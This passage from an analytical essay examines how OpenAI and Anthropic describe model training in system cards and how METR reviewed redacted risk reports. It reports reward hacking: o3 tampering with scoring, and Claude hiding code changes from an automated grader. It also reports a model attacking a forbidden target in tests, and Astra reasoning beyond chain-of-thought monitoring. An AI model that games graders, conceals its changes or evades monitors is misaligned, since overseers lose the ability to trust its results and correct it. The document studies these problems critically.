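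The reliability of those findings depended on the quality of the reasoning available to METR's reviewers. METR therefore gave OpenAI what it called an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test scores and monitoring results were not misleading. The checklist almost certainly asked about training, since METR would have needed to know about anything that might have taught the model to hide its thoughts or abilities.

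The public did not see the full answers. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted further details of the checklist, its specific wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

This arrangement let OpenAI reassure METR without telling its competitors much, and the public learned that METR had found the answers reassuring. But the checklist answers were still OpenAI's own account of its training. If OpenAI had misunderstood that training, for example because of a programming error in a scorer, it could have sincerely given METR a false assurance.

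### Reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the present policy existed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic also shared an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In a March 2026 review that covered both the argument and the redactions, METR (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly.

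METR was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's first regular Risk Report, from February 2026. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the results were of little help in judging the overall risk, given the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the questions, and METR's own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

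The same work showed a weakness in the redaction rules. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the section depended substantially on evidence readers could not see, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

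Anthropic's policy defines a significantly redacted report by what its redactions omit, and leaving evidence out of the report from the start is not a redaction. Anthropic would not have to disclose that such evidence was missing, and the omission would not count towards making a review mandatory. This could be a large gap for training methods, because a writer who expects the company to remove a paragraph about rewards may not write it, even with no intention to deceive.

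Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part of the August report where facts about training should matter most. They described their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they could check whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but not whether the training had gone as described. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after seeing its comments. But a veto can make reviewers cautious even if it is never used, and such a veto would not meet the policy's terms for a mandatory review. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

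METR then compared the public and private versions of another section. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought the company might already have crossed what METR called its early warning threshold. Brinsa sets out the differences in wording. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

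METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A competitor might learn something from a precise measurement of Anthropic's progress, but would probably not benefit from an admission of uncertainty. METR's comparison shows the value of letting a reviewer read both versions, though it was made public more than two months after the report.

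### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review was part of the much larger assessment that METR published the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

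METR called the access unprecedented. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says the access covered metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

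METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team, though not all, agreed. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. With other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Bot Mutiny, the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because the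 company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A better training method is another obvious possibility, but readers of the public version would struggle to assess it because Anthropic's policy allows it to remove such technical details.

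Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative in reaching them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

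Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, on questions where both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. METR admitted, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Outside investigations don't always end this way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, no further redacted information from any of them had been important to its conclusions. Cotra wrote of METR's August investigation into the Hugging Face incident that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as her own. Both of these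 earlier investigations concerned what AI agents had done or might do, whereas the November assessment examined how a company was improving its models so quickly, which is much closer to the secrets a competitor would want.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a critical outsider to see this material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz similarly praises Anthropic for the August report, which he says contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. His praise held only if Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst of it, which only people who have read the full version can check.

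### Whether meeting the research threshold made a review mandatory

The finding that progress had roughly doubled was directly relevant to one of the conditions for mandatory review. Anthropic considers its AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, as long as automated research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the rate with both the one it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

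On 9 November, Mowshowitz quoted Cotra, who thought from reading METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Under the policy's wording, that statement did not by itself make an outside review mandatory. The policy requires a review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model, and the August report described the company's models as of July, before Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The next report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a single model before then, the requirement will not apply to it, because the rule mentions only Risk Reports.

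The next report depends largely on whether Anthropic counts any of its models as highly capable. On the more natural reading of the policy, this condition is now met, because the policy treats an expected doubling as enough to meet the threshold and describes that threshold as reflecting the definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic could still argue that none of its models qualifies, since its conclusion rested on models it had yet to build.

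If Anthropic redacts the same kind of evidence from its next Risk Report as it did from METR's assessment, it will struggle to argue that readers can meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. It could avoid the review by publishing more, which would be good for readers, or by leaving the evidence out of the report from the start. Even then, the trustees could ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, or any section of one, and Anthropic would have to arrange it. The policy allows such a review to be private, however, so the public might still learn nothing about the training.

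## How OpenAI's system cards describe the training of reasoning models

Most outsiders depend mainly on the system card to learn how OpenAI trains a model, though evaluators such as METR may learn a good deal in private. OpenAI's main cards for reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-6.2, have a short section called "Model Data and Training". Between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, the section shrank by about two thirds, and OpenAI hardly changed what it wrote there about reinforcement learning. The company has written much more about how it trains models to be safe.

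### The training passages

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes training in about 310 words, roughly 190 of which are about data. It lists web pages, scientific literature, "reasoning data", paywalled material from partners and OpenAI's own datasets, and describes filters for personal information and harmful content. The rest says that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the models complex reasoning, and that they learn to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". The card does not explain what earned a reward, what did the scoring or which problems the models practised on. This is the December 2024 version. The September version, published with the preview of o1, has the same introduction.

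OpenAI published the card for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. (Its website gives the date as 1 March 2024, which must be a mistake, because the card refers to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.) The training passage was down to about 195 words. One sentence covered all the data sources: the public internet, outside partners, and the company's users, trainers and researchers. Two of the three sentences on filtering came word for word from the o1 card. OpenAI tightened the paragraph on reinforcement learning without adding information.

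After that, OpenAI mostly reused the text. In August 2025, it began the passage on GPT-5 with the sentence about data from the o3 card, and it repeated that sentence in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, from mid-2026, OpenAI kept the four data sentences but edited the last one. OpenAI now wrote that it used classifiers to help "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful content, where the o3 card had only "prevent", and it dropped a mention of its Moderation API, a tool for flagging such content. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI changed its filtering or someone asked for more cautious wording.

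In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described training in about 110 words. It cut the data paragraph to one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and the filtering of personal information but none of the sources. The next five sentences, on reinforcement learning, match the o3 card word for word, except that in one of them OpenAI replaced "Models in the o-series family" with "These models".

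The table shows how much six of the cards disclose about how OpenAI trained the models to reason, graded on the yardstick's four levels. The o1 card reaches level 1 as well as level 2 because, outside the training passage, OpenAI described the models as a transition to slower, more deliberate reasoning.

| Model | Date of card | Length of passage | Data | Reinforcement learning | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
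| o1 | December 2024 | About 310 words | Several kinds of public, partner and in-house data; filtering | Taught the models to reason; nothing on rewards | 1 and 2 |
| o3, o4-mini | April 2025 | About 195 words | Three sources in one sentence; filtering | o1 text, lightly edited; nothing on rewards | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Under a page | o3 text | o3 text | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Under a page | o3 text | o3 text | 2 |
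| GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026 | Under a page | o3 text, filtering sentence edited | o3 text | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 110 words | One sentence, no sources | o3 text, one phrase edited | 2 |

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model came out of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI described the result of the reinforcement learning bet with the same paragraph it had written for o3. The paragraph is presumably accurate for both models, so readers can't learn from it what changed between them.

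The training passages in OpenAI's system cards have become shorter partly because OpenAI now publishes separate summaries of training data under European law. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the card, and covers the types and quantities of data. OpenAI also states there that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which rules out the possibility that Astra is an older model with more reinforcement learning. The card's training passage does not include this fact. Such summaries may come late, however. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after that model's card. The summaries also deal with data, so they do not replace an account of the rewards used in training.

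Even the longer sentence about data had revealed little. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, quotes that sentence from the o3 card and gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

The missing comparison between models' training matters most when a new model does worse than the old one. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, o3's hallucination rate was 33% and o1's was 16%. OpenAI observed that o3 tends to make more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones, and wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. One possible cause is rewards that favour guessing over answering "I don't know". But OpenAI had not described any difference between how it trained o1 and o3, so outsiders had no disclosed change to investigate.

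### What OpenAI discloses about safety training

Elsewhere in the same cards, OpenAI describes safety training more concretely. It wanted o1 to follow OpenAI's instructions over an app developer's, and the developer's over the user's. OpenAI says it collected examples of conflicting messages and trained o1 on them to obey the higher-ranking one. It then tested o1 as a mathematics tutor that must not give away the answer. With that rule in the system message, which ranks highest, o1 resisted users' tricks 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. The cards don't give the same detail about training in mathematics, such as what the problems were or what counted as a good answer.

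According to the Astra card, OpenAI trained the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. In OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. That detail helps readers judge whether the high scores reflect general resistance or familiarity with one attacker's methods.

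OpenAI similarly helped readers interpret a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Testers set very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI wrote that it had not built training tasks like this to improve the result, but had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Six days after publishing the card, it clarified how the test relates to training. The penalty is at least partly a level 3 fact because it concerns what the training rewarded, and readers need it to interpret Astra's result.

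OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again has a section on model data and training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reviews a section on safety training and evaluation, so the card now covers safety in its own section.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI has described two of its safety methods in full research papers. The first is deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of a safety policy and reasons about it before answering. In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that its models could reason about its safety policies in context, but it did not name the method. OpenAI (2025) repeated that sentence in the o3-mini card in January 2025 and added "through deliberative alignment". That card is three months older than o3 and o4-mini, although TechTarget, a technology publisher, later presented the method as new in those two models.

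Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had explained the method in December 2024, in a paper called *Deliberative Alignment*. Earlier safety training showed a model examples of good and bad answers and left it to pick up the rules from them. The new method works with the rules directly:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give the model a risky request together with the relevant part of the safety policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. If the request is for help with forging a document, the chain of thought might cite the rule on fraud and conclude that the model should decline.
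3. A second model, the judge, scores these attempts with the policy in front of it. The developers keep the good ones.
4. They delete the policy from the request and fine-tune the model on what remains, which is the request, the chain of thought and the answer. The model now has to produce reasoning about a policy that it can't see, so it learns the contents of the policy.
5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers to risky requests. At this point it sees the answer but not the chain of thought.

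This is a level 3 disclosure. Guan and colleagues explained what the training rewarded and what information the scorer had, but an outsider would need OpenAI's data and models to reproduce the work.

The deliberative alignment paper is two years old, and its details may not apply to newer models. In the Astra card's section on values training, OpenAI wrote that it taught the model to understand the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, by working through "a large and varied set of examples". That description could fit deliberative alignment, a later version of it or a different method. OpenAI could settle this with a sentence such as "we used the 2024 procedure, and the judge still does not see the chain of thought". It made a similar statement in the GPT-5.2 card, where it described its approach to safety as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

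### Safe completions

The second method deals with requests that might be harmless or harmful. Suppose a user asks how much current it takes to set off a firework igniter. Older safety training taught a model to classify the request as harmless or harmful, then either answer it in full or refuse. Either response can be wrong, since the user may be a hobbyist or may be building a bomb.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe completions as its latest approach to safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The developers stopped training the model mainly to judge the request and began to score the answer instead. They first fine-tuned the model on examples that apply the policy in this way. Then, in reinforcement learning, each answer received one score for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward was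 the product of the two:

reward = safety × helpfulness

An example with invented numbers shows why the developers multiplied the safety and helpfulness scores. Exact instructions for the igniter might score 0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 1 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle and refers the user to the manufacturer's safety manual might score 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, and training makes answers like that one more likely. If the developers had added the scores, the dangerous instructions would have received 0.9, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

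Yuan and colleagues reported that models trained this way were more helpful than models trained to refuse, and that their remaining failures were less severe. The paper's description of what the training rewarded reaches level 3.

### Why the difference in detail matters

OpenAI has sensible reasons to write more about safety training than about capability training. In its framework, it promises information about safeguards for models above a High threshold. Describing safe completions might also help other companies make their models safer, while describing how Astra learned mathematics would help them catch up. These reasons do not show that the published information covers all the training that matters for safety.

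But capability training can also produce unsafe behaviour. METR tested o3 before its release and found that the model tried to cheat the scoring in about 1% of its task attempts. When asked to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing function. A model can learn such tricks when it is trained on tasks that are checked automatically. OpenAI published METR's findings in the o3 card but did not describe the automatic checks it had used in training.

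In a more recent case, OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its own chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the same way with earlier models. The company was still investigating the cause. Although it had identified the stage of training in which a safety problem developed, its training passage on that stage consisted of the five sentences reused from o3's system card.

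### The launch of o1

The o1 launch was the first time a company had to decide how to announce reasoning training to the public. OpenAI released a preview of the model on 12 September 2024, more than a year after its first convincing results. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the model how to think productively" and needed relatively little data.

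Two charts next to this showed o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the computing power used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing power the model used to think about each question. Accuracy rose steadily in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them.

On a logarithmic axis, a steady rise means that each doubling of compute produces the same gain. If a doubling added 5 points, going from 50% to 65% would take three doublings, or eight times the compute. Competitors learned from the chart that more reinforcement learning kept improving results over the whole range OpenAI showed, which was probably the most valuable fact in the announcement. They could not learn how much compute OpenAI had used, or what the same money would have achieved in pretraining. OpenAI had hidden GPT-4's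 compute in a similar way.

Outsiders could also reasonably guess that OpenAI had probably trained o1 on problems that a computer could check, because the largest gains were in mathematics, programming and science, where a problem often has one correct answer. They had little other information. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison relied on OpenAI's own sentence about how it had trained the models, and suggested thinking of them as a specialised extension of the older technique of prompting a model to work step by step.

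The most important unknown was whether the scorer checked only final answers or graded each step of the reasoning. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed details of o1's size, architecture or training, but said that the training had rewarded the models for producing desired reasoning steps. OpenAI's sentence neither supports nor contradicts this. DeepSeek's training method for R1, published four months later, showed that a model could learn to reason without such rewards, but it did not show how OpenAI had trained o1.

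The difference affects safety as well as engineering. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought and reported that it flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. Readers needed to know what the scorer had seen to judge how reassuring that figure was.

o1's training apparently also included RLHF, although the training passage does not mention it. In the section on deception, OpenAI warned that deceptive behaviour might develop if its models exploited flaws in the reward "during the RLHF alignment step", for instance by learning to tell users what they want to hear. The use of RLHF is relevant to the indirect pressure on the chain of thought that Korbak and colleagues later described.

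Despite these gaps, OpenAI made clear at the launch that it had changed its training method and what kind of method the new one was, and no later passage in the table does both.

### Astra and the reports about its architecture

The first information about a technical change in Astra came from the press. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in the forthcoming model. *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), The Information's summary of the story on 2 September, referred to security risks tied to a "new looping reasoning architecture". OpenAI published the system card the next day.

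Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, wrote that the technique affects only part of the model's architecture, so that one block of layers repeats rather than the whole stack. Kahn gave two commercial reasons for using it: studies had found that looped models could match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and reasoning that never appears as text is harder for a competitor to copy by distillation.

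Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had worked out what happened in the Hugging Face incident partly by reading the models' chains of thought.

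Several of the experts were less worried about Astra itself than that OpenAI would make looping normal, and that other companies would then take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, raised this concern with Jakub Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that The Information had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki wrote that he expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture.

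That reply seems to confirm that Astra uses looping to some extent. It left open which layers repeat and how many times, how much computation this saves, whether any earlier model had used the technique, and whether OpenAI had to change its training to make it work. The number of passes matters because it determines how long a calculation the model can do without writing anything down. Take an invented model with 60 layers, 20 of which form a loop. If each token goes through the loop three times, it passes through

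40 + (20 × 3) = 100 layers

in sequence. With thirty passes the total would be 640. The first model is roughly equivalent to a somewhat bigger ordinary transformer, as Raschka argues of looping in general. The second could do much more of its reasoning out of sight. A reader who knows only that OpenAI "limited" the looping can't tell which of these Astra resembles more.

In the card's discussion of why Astra was harder to monitor, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that the changes in Astra's control over its chain of thought were "not differentially due to any architectural changes". It was also fairly confident that grading had put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Both statements about causes are useful, and OpenAI's framework did not clearly require either.

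However, OpenAI's denial about architecture covers only one of the two problems it reported, which is that Astra can better control what it writes in its chain of thought. The other problem is that Astra can do much more with no chain of thought at all. Looping would be expected to affect this second problem because it adds steps of calculation that leave no text. OpenAI had also found in its general research on monitorability that some architectural changes improve performance without a chain of thought. OpenAI wrote that the two problems were correlated, but its denial does not settle whether looping contributed to the second.

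Some news reports went further than the evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) stated as fact that the model does more of its thinking beyond human oversight, while The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported only that researchers believed it appeared to. The test results show that Astra can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, but not how often it does this in ordinary work, where it still produces a chain of thought. They also don't show how much of the ability comes from looping, since better pretraining could have the same effect.

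As The Next Web noted, Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report how well outsiders can monitor their models. OpenAI did this for Astra at some length. It listed the decline among the main findings at the front of the card and wrote that, if the trend continued, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. This was evidence against the release, and the framework's promise to publish "decisive" facts would not have required OpenAI to disclose it.

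It is less clear whether the paper's suggestion about documenting a move to an architecture without a readable chain of thought applies to Astra. OpenAI can reasonably argue that Astra's chain of thought is readable, but this argument depends on how far the company limited the looping, and it gave no figure in its September statements.

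## How Anthropic's and Google's cards describe training

Anthropic and Google describe the training of their reasoning models about as briefly as OpenAI does, and like OpenAI they reuse their own wording. Anthropic's most informative statements about training tend to appear in chapters on testing, in corrections and in separate risk assessments. Google divides what it discloses between a short model card and longer reports.

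### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has a section on training data and process and a shorter one on "extended thinking", Anthropic's name for a mode in which the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Most of the two sections fits on one page.

The first section is largely about data. Anthropic lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, and data it generated itself. It says it did not train the Claude 3 models on any of its users' prompts or the replies they received.

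Anthropic covers the method in a few sentences. The model learned language in pretraining by predicting words, and human feedback then encouraged helpful, harmless and honest answers. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic also used Constitutional AI, in which developers write explicit principles for the model to follow. It drew some of the principles from the UN Declaration of Human Rights. It had also added a principle on respect for disability rights, starting with an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This addition is a small but very clear level 1 disclosure because it identifies the change and the model in which it began.

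Anthropic wrote only that it had trained Claude to use extended thinking through reinforcement learning. Because the feature was new, readers learned that the training method had changed and what kind of method it was, as they had from OpenAI's o1 card. But the section doesn't cover which problems the model was trained on, what earned a reward or whether the scorer had access to the thinking. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, still listed the training method as undisclosed.

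Anthropic partly made up for this by letting users read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had not done with o1. It hoped this would build trust and help researchers study whether the reasoning was faithful, though it worried that the text might also help people get around the model's safeguards. But outsiders could not tell from reading the reasoning whether training had put pressure on what it contained.

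As with OpenAI, the most detailed account of training in the card concerns refusals. Earlier Claude models had often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. To correct this, Anthropic trained a preference model, which predicts the better of two answers, in three steps:

1. It generated prompts that ranged from harmless to harmful, and several responses to each.
2. Automatic classifiers scored the responses for refusing, for breaking the company's policies and for helpfulness.
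3. If at least one response in a pair broke the policies, Anthropic marked the one with the lesser violation as better. If neither did, it marked the more helpful one as better.

This is close to level 3, and it is specific enough to compare with OpenAI's later safe-completions method, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Suppose an answer that slightly breaks a policy scores 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, while a flat refusal scores 1 and 0.1 (these numbers are invented). OpenAI's formula gives the answer 0.72 and the refusal 0.1, so training favours the answer. Anthropic's rule favours the refusal, because any violation takes priority over helpfulness. No such comparison is possible for the two companies' training in mathematics.

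Anthropic reported that unnecessary refusals fell by 45% in standard mode and 31% with extended thinking, compared with the previous Sonnet. It did not specify whether the classifiers scored the thinking as well as the final response, the one fact missing from a full level 3 account.

### What Anthropic kept in later cards

Anthropic's descriptions of training have since become less specific. Anthropic (2026) summarises its system cards on its Transparency Hub website. The summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, describes the training method in two sentences. Anthropic pretrained the model on large, diverse datasets "to acquire language capabilities", a phrase that goes back to the 3.7 card. The model then underwent "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution.

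Anthropic used the same two sentences for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, changing only the model name. It had already used the sentence about post-training for Opus 4.7. The summaries no longer mention reinforcement learning or human feedback in this passage. The wording gives the purpose of the training but not the kind of method, so it does not meet level 2.

The constitution's role in training has also become less clear. The 3.7 card describes it as part of a named technique that Anthropic applied during reinforcement learning. The 2026 summaries describe it as a set of values that the training aims at, and a reader can't tell from them whether Anthropic still uses the earlier technique, has replaced it or has added others.

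Like the summary, the full cards describe training only briefly. According to *Overview*, an online guide to the Claude Mythos Preview card, the training passage is on pages 11 and 12 of 244. In the Opus 5 card, the training passage shares a page with notes on crowd workers and Anthropic's usage policy.

Anthropic's system cards no longer have a separate heading for extended thinking next to the training passage. The Claude 4 card had one, as did the Opus 4.6 card in early 2026. In the Mythos Preview card, published two months later, and the Opus 5 card, a discussion of crowd workers directly follows the training passage. Anthropic may have seen no need to introduce a feature that had become standard, but the topic was no less important to readers, because companies were still changing how they trained models to reason.

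The lists of data sources change from card to card, but it is hard to know what the changes mean. Anthropic had ruled out user data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it was using data from users who had opted in, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The Opus 4.7 summary does not list user data, while the Opus 5.5 summary lists it without qualification. For Sonnet 5.5, released the same month as Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the mix "may" include feedback, bug reports or other data that users had permitted it to use. Anthropic may have trained the two models on different data, or different people may have drafted the two summaries.

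The recent lists show that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 and the three 5.5 models partly on synthetic data "generated by other models". This matters for safety because OpenAI's research on monitorability found that training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Whether that applies here depends on which models wrote the text, whether it included their reasoning and how much of it Anthropic used, none of which the cards disclose.

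The most useful statement about training in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is that the two models have the same weights. According to the card, Fable 5 only adds safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, so any difference in their behaviour comes from those safeguards and not from training. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, listed training data and methods among the things Anthropic had not disclosed, as DeepLearning.AI's earlier article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had.

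### Training facts in the chapters on behaviour

Anthropic discloses more about its training when it has to explain something a model did. Much of this disclosure concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. The Claude 3.7 card already had a short chapter called "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests", with advice for people using the model for programming.

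In the 2026 summaries, Anthropic wrote that in some of the training, Claude had altered code and hidden the changes from an automatic grader to pass. The statement appears in a list of honesty tests for Sonnet 5.5.

This reveals more about the method than the model's entire training passage does. At least some of the training consisted of programming tasks graded by an automatic system, and Claude behaved as if that system could miss some of what Claude did. Those details are most of what a level 3 disclosure contains.

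Anthropic did not say how often this happened, which Claude models did it or what reward the attempts received. The reward matters most, because if the grader passed the altered code, training reinforced the concealment along with the programming. If Anthropic caught the attempts and scored them low, training may have discouraged concealment or favoured attempts that were harder to catch.

Anthropic turned the discovery into a test. It gave models records of these sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without asking about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models tested. This is encouraging evidence about how the model reports to a user, but it doesn't show how often the model would hide a change from an automatic grader, because the test begins after the change has been made.

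The second case concerns test material in the training data. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles with a public training set, a public test set and a semi-private set for official scoring. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training set. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it stated that it had pooled the public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them and trained on the new split.

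Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set, which included puzzles from the training data. The new chart shows scores on the semi-private set, which Anthropic had kept out of training. That set is a fair test of whether the model can solve puzzles it hasn't seen, though practice on puzzles of the same type probably helped.

Anthropic handled the mistake well once it noticed it. In a changelog at the front of the card, it identified the wrong statement and gave the right one. But outsiders could not have found the error themselves, because the card was their only source on what the training data contained. They would be equally unable to find a similar error about any other benchmark if a developer misremembered, or was never told, what a colleague had added to the training data.

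A model can also score low because its developer left something out of training. Opus 5 matched Anthropic's stronger Mythos-class models on many practical tasks but was weaker at hacking and at biological work that could be misused. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this weakness "in part" to Anthropic's "avoiding relevant training". A low score after little training may mean that the model could learn quickly, whereas a low score after heavy training would suggest a real limit. This matters if someone steals the weights and trains the model further.

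Anthropic has also dealt with a subtler problem, which is that a test can become less reliable when developers use it to guide training. Suppose they test ten unfinished versions of a model for sabotage and continue with the one that scores best. The final model's good score then partly reflects their choice. If they keep adjusting the training until the score improves, the score may measure little except success on that test. Researchers call this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

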